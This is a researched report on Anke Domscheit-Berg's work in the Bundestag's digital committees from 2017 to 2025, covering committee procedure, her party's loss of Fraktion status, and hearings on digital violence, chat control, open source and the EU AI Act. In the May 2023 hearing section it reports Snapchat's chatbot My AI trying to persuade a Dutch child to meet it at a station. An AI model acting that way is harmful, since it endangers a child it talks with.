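# Anke Domscheit-Berg in the Bundestag's digital committees, 2017–2025

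## The two committees and her place in them

Anke Domscheit-Berg, born in East Germany in 1968, is a German politician and activist who sat in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, from October 2017 to March 2025. According to Globewomen's *Anke Domscheit-Berg Bio*, she had previously worked at the consultancies Accenture and McKinsey, and as Director of Government Relations at Microsoft Germany. She had joined and left both the Greens and the Pirate Party by the time The Left (Die Linke), a socialist party, put her on its Brandenburg list for the 2017 election as a non-member. She joined The Left in 2021, won a second term that autumn and did not stand in 2025.

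From 2017 to 2025, The Left was in opposition and Domscheit-Berg sat on the Bundestag's digital committee, called the Committee on the Digital Agenda (Ausschuss Digitale Agenda) in the 2017–2021 term and the Committee on Digital Affairs (Ausschuss für Digitales) in the next. An opposition member cannot expect to win many votes in a committee, but she can propose experts, question them and ministers, table motions with her party and send the government written questions. How much she can achieve this way depends on what the committee may deal with and on her party's standing in the chamber, much of which The Left lost in December 2023.

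### What the committees could and could not do

Bundestag committees prepare the decisions that the plenary takes. In a September 2024 ruling (Omnilex, 2024), the Federal Constitutional Court described committees as taking on much of the plenary's detailed deliberation, information gathering and scrutiny of the government. Parliamentary groups with full rights, called Fraktionen, hold committee seats in proportion to their size. When the plenary refers a bill, motion or report, it names one lead committee, which drafts the recommendation for the final vote. Other committees may advise the lead committee, but it need not follow their advice.

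Paragraph 62 of the Bundestag's rules of procedure also allows a committee to take up a subject within its remit without a referral. In this own-initiative work (Selbstbefassung), the committee can ask ministers and officials for reports or invite outside experts to a public hearing.

In the first term the digital committee did most of its work on its own initiative. Its closing account, the Bundestag's *Bilanz der Arbeit des Ausschusses Digitale Agenda* (2021), lists only four papers on which it took the lead: the government's digital strategy, the outline of a data strategy, the finished data strategy, and a European Commission communication on data. None was a bill, so other committees led on every bill on a digital subject, and the digital committee could at most advise. It "took note" of all four papers on 19 May 2021, more than two years after the plenary had referred the first of them.

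It met 85 times in that term. Seventy-four sessions were closed, a practice Domscheit-Berg sought to change, and 11 were public hearings or expert discussions. Members heard around 40 reports. Fifteen members of the "digital cabinet", a cabinet committee of the chancellor and all ministers, appeared in turn to answer for their departments. Representatives of Google, Facebook and Twitter also appeared. Topics of the public sessions included quantum computing, blockchain, Facebook's planned currency Libra and digital violence against women. None of the public sessions focused mainly on artificial intelligence, though the experts at a hearing on elections discussed algorithmic selection. The Bundestag had a separate commission of inquiry on AI in those years, and Domscheit-Berg was a deputy member.

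Committees kept the same formal powers after the 2021 election, but the work the plenary sent the digital committee changed. In January 2024 it became the lead committee on the government's bill to apply in Germany the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets out the duties of online platforms. Fourteen other committees advised. At the hearing on the bill, Dirk Freytag of the digital-industry association BVDW remarked that it was the first bill the committee had led since the election, more than two years earlier, according to the Bundestag's verbatim transcript, *Wortprotokoll der 57. Sitzung* (2024).

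Most referred papers still came to the committee for advice only. The agenda for 13 December 2023, in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 54. Sitzung* (2023), is a fair sample. It listed four government reports that the committee had taken up on its own initiative, one paper on which it had the lead (a technology assessment of AI and distributed ledgers in public administration) and ten on which it advised, from two health-data bills to the digitalisation of farming. Members dealt with nearly all the referred papers without debate. Someone had asked to discuss the health bills but withdrew the request because time was short.

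An advisory vote could also have no effect. In the same session, Reinhard Brandl of the conservative CDU/CSU complained that the governing coalition had replaced a set of budget amendments after the committee voted on them, and that nobody had asked the committee to vote on the new ones. The chair, Tabea Rößner of the Greens, agreed that this was not in order but could only offer to pass the complaint on to the budget committee. The same division of labour applied to Domscheit-Berg's own proposals. Her motion for an "offline access act" (Offlinezugangsgesetz) was on the digital committee's agenda in November 2023, but the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 52. Sitzung* (2023) lists the interior committee as the lead committee.

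### Seats, sessions and titles

The second committee was half as large again as the first, and The Left's share of it was smaller.

| Full members | June 2021 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 7 | 9 |
| SPD | 5 | 10 |
| Greens | 2 | 5 |
| FDP | 2 | 4 |
| AfD | 3 | 4 |
| The Left | 2 | 1 |
| Non-attached | 1 | 1 |

The usual figure of 21 members for the first term excludes the non-attached member. The Left's two seats in that term belonged to Domscheit-Berg and Petra Sitte. By February 2024, Domscheit-Berg was the party's only full member and Sitte was her deputy. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 80. Sitzung* (2025) lists the same arrangement on 29 January 2025. As this was the 80th session, the committee held at least 80 in the second term, close to the number in the first. Counting closed and public sessions separately would be less informative for the second term than for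 2017–2021, because the second committee opened single agenda items to the public during otherwise closed sessions.

In the first term Domscheit-Berg was The Left's group coordinator (Obfrau), an office within the committee that carries some influence over the agenda. Coordinators speak for their Fraktion in the committee and meet before its sessions to settle which items to debate, which to postpone and how much time each side gets. She was also her party's spokesperson on digital policy. The OECD, which listed her in its network of parliamentarians, called her "speaker for internet policy". A spokesperson represents the party's line to the press and the public, but the title gives her no rights in a committee.

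Her exact title in the second committee is less certain, because the membership lists in its transcripts show that she was a full member but do not give offices. She was probably coordinator again for most of the term, since her party had no other full member to send to the coordinators' meetings. She was almost certainly not coordinator between the end of the Fraktion in December 2023 and the recognition of its successor in February 2024, because the coordinators met without her in those weeks and decided on her speaking time.

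### How a hearing runs

Each side proposes its experts weeks before a public hearing, and footnotes in the committee's published list show who proposed each one. The Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen* (2024), for a hearing on data policy that June, shows that The Left proposed the Austrian privacy lawyer Max Schrems. The footnotes make it possible to distinguish the experts Domscheit-Berg's party proposed from those she only questioned.

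The committee then sends all the experts a joint list of questions. They may answer in writing, and the committee puts their statements on its website before the session, so members arrive knowing roughly what each expert thinks.

Rößner explained the rest of the procedure at the opening of the Digital Services Act hearing on 21 February 2024. Each of the nine experts had five minutes for an opening statement. Each Fraktion and The Left then had five minutes for questions and answers combined, in an order based on the size of the Fraktionen. Experts replied without waiting for the chair to call them, since the committee wanted a real dialogue, and a gong sounded ten seconds before each five-minute period ended. If time allowed, a further round followed, which the chair could shorten. Parliamentary television broadcast the hearing live, and stenographers transcribed it verbatim.

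A member who spends two minutes on a preamble has three left for all the answers she wants, and with nine experts in the room she cannot question most of them. The smallest party also goes last, after the others have asked the obvious questions. But it gets as much time as the largest party, far more than its share of seats would give it.

### The minor inquiry

Written questions do not depend on the committee's timetable. The most important form is the minor inquiry (Kleine Anfrage), a set of questions that a Fraktion, or five per cent of all members, can put to the federal government. According to the Bundestag's research service, the questioners submit the inquiry to the president of the Bundestag, who forwards it to the government. The questions must concern specific matters of fact for which the government is responsible, and must not contain unobjective claims or judgements. The government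 has fourteen days to reply in writing, or somewhat longer if both sides agree.

No majority can vote such an inquiry down, and it takes up no time in the chamber, so it is one of the easiest ways for a small opposition party to get information out of ministries. A single member cannot table one alone, though, because the right belongs to the Fraktion.

### From Fraktion to Gruppe

A Fraktion needs five per cent of the Bundestag's members, which meant 37 in the 2021–2025 term. The Left had 38, so it could lose only one. In October 2023 ten of its members, most prominently Sahra Wagenknecht, left the party. The Fraktion dissolved itself with effect from 6 December because it no longer had enough members (Bundestag, 2024). All 38, including Domscheit-Berg, became non-attached members.

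A non-attached member sits in a committee as an advisory member, who may speak but not vote. On 13 December 2023 the digital committee set further rules for advisory members. They could ask questions on each item under debate for half as long as a Fraktion, up to two minutes. If an item had several rounds, they could do so only once. The same limit applied in hearings, where they would have had two minutes to a Fraktion's five. They would learn before a session which items the coordinators had put up for debate, but would not receive the minutes of the coordinators' meetings. The decision did not cover whether they could propose experts.

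Domscheit-Berg objected immediately. She accepted a cap of two minutes but wanted the committee to count a Fraktion's time over all rounds. She pointed out that the majority could in theory hold a very short first round, give her half of that time, and then talk at length in a second round without her. She called this "highly undemocratic" and asked for the remark to go into the record. Rößner replied that the committee had already applied the same rule to Joana Cotar, another non-attached member, and that nobody had minded. Tobias Bacherle of the Greens said that the first round had never been the shorter one, but conceded that the text of the decision did not guarantee this. Jens Zimmermann of the SPD rejected the insinuation. He called the rule generous because, in a four-minute round, three non-attached members would have six minutes together, while a Fraktion with nine or ten members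 would have four.

Nobody gave an example of the manipulation she feared, and Zimmermann's sum is correct. But the rule put her at a considerable disadvantage even when the committee applied it in good faith. Later in that session the government was to report on the outcome of the negotiations on the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, and the coordinators had planned two rounds of three minutes for each Fraktion. Under the new rule, each Fraktion would get six minutes in total and she would get ninety seconds. The committee adopted the rule, with the far-right AfD voting against it and Domscheit-Berg not entitled to vote.

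This phase lasted about eight weeks. On 2 February 2024 the Bundestag recognised the 28 remaining members as a Gruppe, a grouping with fewer rights than a Fraktion. The full decision is in the Bundestag's *Bildung von Fraktionen und Gruppen* (2025), a chapter of its data handbook. The decision restored almost all their rights in committees, where members sent by the Gruppe had the same rights as those sent by a Fraktion, including the vote. In 1991 the PDS, a forerunner of The Left, had gone to the Constitutional Court over its own status as a Gruppe, and the court had ruled that the Bundestag must give such a group the rights of a "Fraktion in the committee" where its size entitles it to a seat.

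Equal rights on paper did not settle how committees would apply them. In the education committee, The Left tabled a motion asking for the same speaking time as a Fraktion and at least one expert of its own at hearings, which suggests that it could not take either for granted there. The motion is preserved in the Bundestag's *Anlagenkonvolut*. In the digital committee, Domscheit-Berg had both within months. She had a full five minutes at the hearing of 21 February, and Schrems was added to the June list at her party's proposal.

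The Gruppe's lasting losses were outside the committees. It received only half the basic state grant for parliamentary work, and many procedural motions needed the support of 37 members, while it had only 28. It could also table no more than ten major and minor inquiries a month in total, or about one per member every three months.

All 28, including Domscheit-Berg, had tried to remove this cap before the vote. Bartsch, Sitte and colleagues (2024) argued in their amendment, *Anerkennung und Rechtsstellung der Gruppe Die Linke im 20. Deutschen Bundestag*, that members use minor inquiries to gather facts for later motions, so limiting questions also limits proposals. They added that inquiries do not affect the agenda of the plenary or the committees, so the smooth running of parliament is no reason to limit them. They also pointed out that the Bundestag had set no such limit for groups in the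 1990s. The precedent is the stronger part of their case. The claim about the agenda is true, but it leaves out the work that inquiries create for ministries.

The plenary kept the cap, and the Gruppe challenged it in the Constitutional Court. According to a Bundestag paper on the case, the applicants argued that the cap violated their free mandate under Article 38 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, and asked for an interim order to lift it immediately. Das Parlament, the Bundestag's newspaper, later reported that The Left and Wagenknecht's group could again submit as many inquiries as they liked until the court had ruled.

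## Hearings on digital rights and the experts she invited

In a 2025 interview with the computer magazine c't, published in English by heise online as *Anke Domscheit-Berg*, Domscheit-Berg said she had worked as "the long arm of civil society" in the Bundestag and had drawn her experts from that community. She named four close contacts: the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a hackers' association; the Society for Civil Rights (Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, GFF), which brings test cases on fundamental rights; Wikimedia, which supports Wikipedia; and F5, an alliance of five digital-rights organisations that includes GFF, Wikimedia and AlgorithmWatch.

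The committee's expert lists largely support her account. Outside the AI hearings, the footnotes list four experts whom The Left proposed in the second term, and all four worked for civil-society organisations. One came from GFF and one from AlgorithmWatch, but none came from the CCC or Wikimedia. The footnotes attribute the proposals to the party's Bundestag group, not to individual members. Domscheit-Berg was The Left's spokesperson on the subject, so she probably chose the experts, though Petra Sitte was also a full member of the committee in March 2023 and may have influenced the choices.

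### Digital violence against women and girls

On 24 March 2021 the Committee on the Digital Agenda held a two-hour hearing on digital violence. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 76. Sitzung* (2021) lists a single item, which combined the subject, taken up on the committee's own initiative, with a motion from The Left that had Domscheit-Berg as first signatory.

The motion *Digitale Gewalt gegen Frauen* (Domscheit-Berg, Möhring and colleagues, 2020) grew out of a minor inquiry in which The Left asked the government how common digital violence against women was. The government replied that police and court statistics could not show this because nobody recorded the relevant details. The signatories argued that the Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women, obliged Germany to find out. They also cited a survey by the children's charity Plan International, in which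 70 per cent of the girls questioned in Germany had experienced harassment on social media.

Their examples went well beyond abusive posts to include hidden cameras in changing rooms, former partners who control the heating or door locks remotely, and stalkerware, which lets someone else read a person's messages and follow their location. They noted that even a new phone may not protect a woman from stalkerware if her children come back from visiting their father with devices he has tampered with.

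The motion had fifteen demands. The main ones called on the government to:

- define digital gender-based violence, with a minimum list of acts that ran from threats and doxing (publishing someone's private details) to sexual deepfakes and surveillance through smart devices;
- add the forms of digital violence to police and court statistics, broken down by sex, and pay for a study of its extent and consequences;
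- give judges and prosecutors both a right and a duty to take further training, and work with the federal states on the training of police;
- press the states to set up specialised police units and prosecutors' offices;
- give advice centres and women's shelters more staff, training and secure IT, and help the states build technical centres that could examine victims' devices.

The Left also called for direct changes to the law. It wanted to allow stalkerware only if its installation was clearly visible on the device, and to let victims ask a court to block social media accounts used for unlawful statements or stalking.

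Policing, most courts and much of the advice system are matters for the states, so on many points the federal government could only have urged the states to act or given them money. The motion called for "sufficient" funding without specifying an amount. The study, the stalkerware rule and the changes to criminal law were easier to carry out because the federal level could do these without the states.

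Six experts attended:

- Dirk Heckmann of the Technical University of Munich
- Johannes-Wilhelm Rörig, the federal commissioner on child sexual abuse
- Friederike Behrendt, a cyberstalking counsellor
- Ann Cathrin Riedel of LOAD, an association for liberal internet policy
- Katja Grieger of bff, the federation of women's advice and rape crisis centres
- Josephine Ballon of HateAid, which supports victims of online hate

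The list of experts for this hearing has no footnotes showing who nominated them. Some of the six experts shared aims with the motion, but that does not show who proposed them.

The Left's influence is easier to see in the 27 written questions that the committee sent the experts. The list names no authors, but at least five questions follow the motion so closely that they almost certainly came from The Left. These concern whether wider statistics and a study would be useful and sufficient, whether judges and prosecutors needed compulsory training, whether specialised prosecutors made sense, whether technical centres would help shelters, and whether the law should ban hidden recording devices and stalkerware. Another question concerns the motion's premise: how far is it sensible to distinguish between the sexes at all when recording and fighting digital violence?

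Ballon (2021), in *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung im Ausschuss für Digitale Agenda*, agreed with The Left on evidence. Her first recommendation was to carry out studies and break down the crime statistics, so that policy could start from actual needs. Her second was a nationwide network of advice centres specialising in digital violence, whereas The Left mainly wanted to strengthen the existing centres and give them technical support. Grieger's federation represented more than 200 of these existing centres, according to bff's *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog für die öffentliche Anhörung des Ausschusses Digitale Agenda* (2021).

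There is a good reason for each approach. Digital and physical violence often occur together, as the motion stressed, so with a separate network, a woman facing both might have to go to two places for help. But the motion also conceded that the existing centres were chronically underfunded and had no extra resources for digital cases.

The digital committee was not the lead committee on the motion. The Bundestag's closing account of the committee summarises The Left's demands but includes no vote on them and nothing the experts said. The Bundestag very probably never adopted the motion, because the governing CDU/CSU and SPD had a majority and undecided motions lapsed when the term ended that autumn.

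In the next term, the new coalition of SPD, Greens and FDP promised a law against digital violence. Domscheit-Berg, Gohlke and colleagues pointed out in a minor inquiry, *Datenlage zu verschiedenen Formen digitaler Gewalt, Regelungslücken und Handlungsbedarf*, that the coalition had not explained what it meant by the term. A definition had been the first demand of the 2020 motion. The Left continued to pursue the matter after Domscheit-Berg left parliament. In July 2026 the government answered another of the party's inquiries, *Zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/1385 zur Bekämpfung von Gewalt gegen Frauen* (2026), on how Germany was applying a 2024 EU directive to digital gender-based violence.

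### Chat control

The verbatim transcript of a hearing on 1 March 2023 shows how she used an expert her own side had proposed. The hearing was about the European Commission's May 2022 proposal for a regulation to combat child sexual abuse. Under the draft, messaging and hosting services would first have to reduce the risk of abuse on their platforms. If that was not enough, they could be ordered to search users' content for known abuse images, new ones, and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so a provider would have to scan it on the user's device (client-side scanning). Critics called the whole plan "chat control".

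According to the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2023), The Left proposed Felix Reda of GFF for this hearing. The SPD, a governing party, proposed the CCC's speaker, Elina Eickstädt, the Greens chose Ella Jakubowska of the European network EDRi, and the FDP chose Teresa Widlok of LOAD. Domscheit-Berg was therefore far from the only member with links to digital-rights groups.

The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 30. Sitzung* (2023) records two rounds of questions. Domscheit-Berg put all her questions to Reda. Every other Fraktion that had proposed an expert also questioned at least one it had not proposed.

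The German government had said that it supported the regulation in principle because it would otherwise lose its influence on the details. Domscheit-Berg first asked Reda, who had been a rapporteur in the European Parliament, whether outright opposition like Austria's had less effect. Reda thought it had more, because the Commission had little reason to make concessions unless it expected a rejection. He thought the best step was a formal statement by the Bundestag under Article 23 of the Basic Law, which the government must take into account in EU negotiations. If Germany joined Austria and the Netherlands, they would need only one more large or medium-sized country for a blocking minority among the member states.

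She then asked how a service could verify the age of minors, some of whom have no identity card. Reda replied that the draft required services to recognise adults, to prevent the grooming of children, and app stores to recognise minors, to keep them away from risky apps. In practice, Reda said, everyone would have to prove their age. People without papers would be shut out, and alternatives such as face scans were invasive and prone to error.

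She then asked what this meant for open source software, whose code anyone may inspect and change. Reda said that anyone could remove the age check from the code of an app such as the messenger Signal. Alternative app stores such as F-Droid had no central body that could run age checks, so the rule would push users back to Apple and Google. The CCC had already made a similar criticism in *Stellungnahme an den Ausschuss für Digitales zur CSA-Verordnung (“Chatkontrolle”)* (Eickstädt, 2023), which has a section on the lack of understanding of open source in the draft.

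In the second round, Domscheit-Berg asked about the draft's legal basis. The Commission had relied on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows common rules for the internal market. Reda explained that this confined the draft to regulating businesses, so it could not include much of what the experts had recommended, such as prevention work and better-equipped police. One could therefore oppose the draft and still support protecting children. The question was probably her most useful, because Reda's answer explained why the Commission had proposed a technical solution.

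She also asked whether others could use the same technology to search for different content. Services recognise known images by their hash values, a kind of digital fingerprint. She pointed out that nobody can turn a hash back into the image, so no scientist, journalist or member of parliament could check what a database of hashes contained. Reda shared the concern and added that cloud providers would have an incentive to scan private files "voluntarily" to avoid an official order, and that nobody would supervise what they were looking for.

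No expert supported the draft as a whole, and Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP said he had never seen this at a public hearing. Markus Hartmann, a senior prosecutor whom the CDU/CSU had proposed, made the best case for parts of it. He said most of these crimes take place on ordinary messengers, chat platforms and file hosts, not on the darknet. German investigators rely on reports from outside Europe in very many cases, so a European reporting duty and a European centre made sense to him. He also found scanning for known images acceptable on providers' servers, but not on users' devices.

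Joachim Türk of the child protection association Kinderschutzbund, an SPD nominee, rejected scanning private chats without suspicion but wanted searches of the public internet for known images to continue. He argued that investigators would otherwise be blind, and that where they find old material they usually find new material too.

Martin Steinebach of the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology, who had helped to develop all three kinds of detector, gave figures that supported Hartmann's distinction. He said hash matching was reliable, but put the realistic error rate for unknown images at around ten per cent and cited rates of ten to twenty per cent from the literature for grooming. With billions of images a day, people would have to check many millions of false alarms by hand. Developers could cut false alarms to one in a thousand, but the system might then detect only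 one or two in a thousand of the images it was meant to find.

Reda's main objection, which better software would not have answered, was that reading the content of private messages without suspicion violates the essence of the right to privacy, whether or not the messages are encrypted. He cited the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Digital Rights Ireland*. If he was right, Hartmann's compromise was unlawful too, at least for private messages. This was the most important disagreement among the experts, and Domscheit-Berg did not put it to Hartmann. She had little time to do so, with ten minutes over two rounds, but her choice produced a detailed account of one position without testing it.

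In October 2025, after the term had ended, the Greens asked the Bundestag to adopt an Article 23 statement on the same EU proposal, as Reda had advised. They were by then in opposition and made the request in the motion *Überwachung privater Kommunikation verhindern* (Dillschneider, von Notz and colleagues, 2025).

### Open source

The hearing on open source took place on 4 December 2024, a month after the governing coalition had collapsed, so there was little prospect of legislation before the election. Domscheit-Berg had been asking the government in written inquiries about its spending on open-source software. The Left proposed Alexander Sander of the Free Software Foundation Europe as an expert, according to the Bundestag's expert list. His written statement, *Öffentliche Anhörung „Open Source“* (Free Software Foundation Europe, 2024), began by defining software as free if its licence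 lets everyone use, understand, share and improve it, and as proprietary if the licence withholds any of these rights.

Two experts proposed by the CDU/CSU also saw a case for open source. Decker, in *Stellungnahme Anhörung „Open Source“ im Ausschuss für Digitales*, listed security that outsiders can check, savings on licence fees and greater technological independence among its advantages. Oliver Grün, who represented medium-sized IT firms, said Germany had fallen behind and depended heavily on foreign technology, a situation he called alarming in *Stellungnahme Öffentliche Anhörung des Ausschusses für Digitales zum Thema „Open Source“* (2024).

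In the Bundestag's *Fragenkatalog* (2024), the committee asked for reasons for and against a minimum share of open source in public procurement. A fixed share would give authorities a clear target and suppliers a dependable market, but it could lead an authority to buy a weaker product because of its licence. The FDP's nominee, Peter Ganten of the Open Source Business Alliance, stressed that open source is not a technology of its own (Ganten 2024, in *Öffentliche Anhörung zu Open Source*). On that view, a quota would govern the rights a buyer receives, not how well the software works.

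### Confirmed nominations

The Left also proposed Matthias Spielkamp, executive director of AlgorithmWatch, for the hearing on the Digital Services Act bill, according to the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen*. Three of the four confirmed cases outside the AI hearings date from when The Left was a Gruppe.

| Hearing | Date | Expert nominated by The Left | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat control | 1 March 2023 | Felix Reda | Society for Civil Rights (GFF) |
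| Digital Services Act bill | 21 February 2024 | Matthias Spielkamp | AlgorithmWatch |
| Data policy | June 2024 | Max Schrems | noyb, a privacy organisation |
| Open source | 4 December 2024 | Alexander Sander | Free Software Foundation Europe |

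## Hearings and debates on algorithms and AI

In Domscheit-Berg's first term, the committee dealt with algorithms mainly as a problem of online platforms. On 10 April 2019, experts at a public hearing discussed online manipulation and algorithmic selection, in which a platform's software decides which posts each user sees. The committee also dealt with the October 2019 report of the Data Ethics Commission, a government-appointed expert body. The report proposed sorting algorithmic systems into five levels by the harm they could do, with no special rules for the lowest level and a ban on the highest. The EU later built its AI Act on a similar idea. Most of the committee's sessions in that term were closed, so outsiders cannot tell what Domscheit-Berg asked about such reports. Her questions on AI are much easier to follow in the second term, when the committee held three public hearings on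 the subject.

### September 2022: AI in public authorities

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act would have banned a few uses of AI and set requirements for "high-risk" systems, those used in ways the Commission considered dangerous to safety or fundamental rights, such as in recruitment and policing. Most other AI would have faced few new rules. On 26 September 2022 the committee heard eight experts on the draft and on Europe's competitiveness in AI and blockchain.

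The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 17. Sitzung* (2022) shows that Domscheit-Berg put all her questions, over two rounds, to Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch. It does not record who proposed which expert. The Left probably nominated Müller, since no other member questioned her and Domscheit-Berg later questioned Felix Reda, a confirmed nominee of the party, in the same way.

Domscheit-Berg first asked whether every AI system used by a public body should count as high-risk and appear in a public register if it affected people's rights or critical infrastructure. The alternative she raised was to register all public-sector AI, whatever its risk class. Müller preferred the second option. She argued that nobody could determine a system's risk in advance, because it depended on how an authority used it. Authorities should therefore, she said, assess the effects on fundamental rights before and during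 use, and register every system with a few facts about who used it and why. According to Müller, the German government had called for such a register from the start.

Domscheit-Berg then asked about separate rules for public-sector AI. Müller saw some advantages but thought public and private AI would be hard to separate, because private companies develop many of the systems that authorities use. She was much more critical of a proposal in the Council, where the member states negotiate, to exempt AI for national security from the Act. She said that "national security" was a vague term and that authorities could invoke it to use systems that the Act would otherwise ban.

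In the second round, Domscheit-Berg turned to facial recognition. The governing parties had promised in their coalition agreement to have EU law rule out biometric recognition in public spaces. The draft banned only "remote" identification, and she asked whether that would protect her from someone sitting opposite her on the underground. She also criticised the exceptions, such as the one for preventing terrorism.

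Müller listed further gaps in the ban, which applied only to live identification by law enforcement. It did not cover schools, transport companies or private firms, or later searches of recorded video. She added that cameras capable of such identification can deter people from joining a demonstration even when the system is off, because nobody can see whether it is running. She also wanted associations to be able to sue on behalf of those affected, since discrimination by AI is often systematic and individual victims are hard to identify.

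Domscheit-Berg's last question was about self-assessment. Under the draft, most providers of high-risk AI would check for themselves whether their systems met the requirements. One of her inquiries had found 86 uses of AI in federal authorities, which had classified the risk of only one. Müller said some areas might need compulsory independent audits, but in others self-assessment could be enough if the public could look the system up in a register.

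Two other experts criticised self-assessment more strongly. Joachim Bühler of the TÜV association compared it to letting his children mark their own dictations. The association's members test technical products and would gain business from compulsory tests. Oliver Suchy of the trade union confederation DGB did not see the point of creating a high-risk category and then leaving the checks to the providers. Patrick Glauner, an AI professor who spoke for the industry association KI Bundesverband, said that some people would earn a great deal from the Act, but he did not name TÜV.

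The experts also disagreed about how many systems the strict rules would cover. Bühler cited estimates of 5 to 15 per cent of all AI. Glauner suspected the share would be closer to 100 per cent, because the wording was so loose that even a Google search might qualify if its results could cause psychological harm. Catelijne Muller, president of the AI policy organisation ALLAI, pointed out that high-risk AI would remain legal and only have to meet higher standards.

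The burden on small firms was a more serious objection. Jonas Andrulis, founder of the Heidelberg AI company Aleph Alpha, said that documentation and certification already required a huge effort from his company, and that comparable firms in the US and China did not face these hurdles. Domscheit-Berg did not question Glauner or Andrulis, so she did not find out which of her preferred duties they considered workable.

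### May 2023: generative AI

By the next hearing, on 24 May 2023, ChatGPT had changed the debate. The Commission's draft AI Act had not covered generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Most generative AI runs on foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many uses, so they fit badly into a law that sorts AI by use. The Council wanted to let the Commission regulate them later. Two committees of the European Parliament had voted on 11 May to set requirements for them in the Act itself. The hearing was timely because the three EU institutions were about to negotiate a common text and the digital committee led on the subject in the Bundestag.

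The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023) records several experts arguing for lighter rules. Andrulis compared the draft to a law that makes computer manufacturers answer for the nasty letters people write on their machines. He said a developer of foundation models could not foresee or control how its customers used them. He added that vague terms and changing drafts made those customers hesitate, and that each new requirement took up staff time that a small company needed for research.

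Rasmus Rothe, chair of the KI Bundesverband and co-founder of the AI company Merantix, said the same model could write a birthday card or fake news, so what mattered was how it was used. He thought even a perfect law would be out of date within a few years. He proposed more self-certification, private bodies that would approve models as a kind of "TÜV for AI", and expert review of especially safety-critical applications, similar to that of the US Food and Drug Administration.

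Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, took a middle position. He wanted some minimum standards for all foundation models, for example on training data and hate speech, but would have attached most duties to high-risk applications. He argued that it made little sense to work through a million possible uses in advance when only some would ever happen. He also warned that compliance costs are partly fixed, so Google and Microsoft could bear them easily but smaller European firms could not. Hacker disclosed that he had advised the European Parliament, and said its text was moving closer to his position but still put risk management in the wrong place.

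The argument about fixed costs is plausible, but nobody could say how large they were. When Funke-Kaiser of the FDP asked for a figure, Rothe replied that the text changed too often to give one. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute disputed that only the use matters. She compared a foundation model to clay that others make into vases or ashtrays. If the clay is toxic, whatever they make from it is toxic too, and bias and privacy problems pass in the same way from a model into the products built on it.

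Domscheit-Berg had five minutes and asked three main questions. She first asked Catelijne Muller whether national or international authorities should check high-risk systems, foundation models and their applications before release, noting that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed this to the US Senate. "The simple answer is: yes," Muller replied. She criticised the draft for requiring only self-assessment for high-risk systems other than biometric ones, and wanted a third party to assess them.

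Muller had given her reasons in her opening statement. She said that OpenAI had itself described many of the risks of its model GPT-4, which made it easy to draw conclusions for particular uses. A system that makes things up was unsuitable for medical diagnosis, she argued, and a biased one was unsuitable for recruitment. To those who called the requirements technically impossible, she replied that if nobody could build a car with brakes, we would do without the car. Society had lived without these systems until recently, she said, and could wait for safer ones.

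This answers the complaint that the rules are too demanding, but it is less convincing on how to test a foundation model whose uses nobody knows yet. Muller's short reply did not explain how to do this or say whether the third party should be an authority or a private body. Altman's support was also weaker evidence than it might seem. Shortly before, Rothe had said that regulation helps firms like OpenAI defend their position by making it harder for smaller competitors to enter the market. But Rothe also wanted outside bodies to approve models, so he and Muller may have agreed more on this point than on regulation in general. Domscheit-Berg could have asked Rothe whether such approval should be compulsory.

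Hacker described an alternative in the second round. Registered organisations, or perhaps an authority, would test models and report dangerous outputs, such as instructions for a biological weapon. The developer would then have to fix the problem very quickly. This system would be easier to set up than prior approval, but testers would find many dangers only after people had started using the model.

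In her second question, Domscheit-Berg asked how Muller judged government secrecy about AI in law enforcement and the intelligence services, and what the AI Act would do about it. Replying to an inquiry from Domscheit-Berg, the government had just refused to say anything about AI in these areas, even in classified form. She argued that they were especially prone to violations of fundamental rights, and that parliament could not exercise control without transparency.

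Muller expected the Act to treat AI in law enforcement as high-risk, so the police would have to meet transparency requirements and register their systems in an EU database. This was one reason she opposed the national security exemption that the member states had proposed. She said that almost anything could count as national security, and that security and law enforcement were the areas where AI could do the most damage. Angela Müller had made much the same case eight months earlier.

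Domscheit-Berg put the third question to Gerhard Schabhüser, vice-president of the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), whom no other member questioned. She asked whether the draft dealt adequately with the security risks of generative AI. She mentioned insecure AI-written software that might spread in large quantities, and direct attacks such as malware, the manipulation of people and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text that a model processes.

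Schabhüser rated the threat as fairly high but manageable. He doubted that the Act went into such detail and expected more specific rules to fill the gap later, but the exchange left open what those rules should contain. He had been blunter about the preparations in his opening statement, saying that Germany had wasted time over the previous two years on standards and test methods.

Petra Sitte took The Left's three minutes in the second round. She pointed to a possible loophole in the draft, which exempted systems developed solely for research, because OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research prototype while offering it to the public. Muller agreed that society should not serve as a free testing ground. She cited Snapchat's chatbot My AI, which had tried to persuade a Dutch child to meet it at Amsterdam's central station. Sitte also asked Hacker how authors could keep their works out of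 training data. He called for a technical standard for opting out, but considered the issue very complicated for models that companies had already trained.

Only The Left's two members addressed questions to Muller by name, so the party had probably proposed her. Sitte's question to Hacker shows that the party did not always question only sympathetic experts.

Rößner, the chair, announced that the government would report on the negotiations at the session after next and that the committee would invite a representative of the Commission.

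### May 2024: what Germany could still decide

The third hearing took place on 15 May 2024, six days before the Council was due to approve the final text. The Act would apply directly in Germany, so the committee asked the experts what the Bundestag could still decide. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024), Rößner gave The Left, now a Gruppe, half the speaking time of a Fraktion, unlike at the February hearing.

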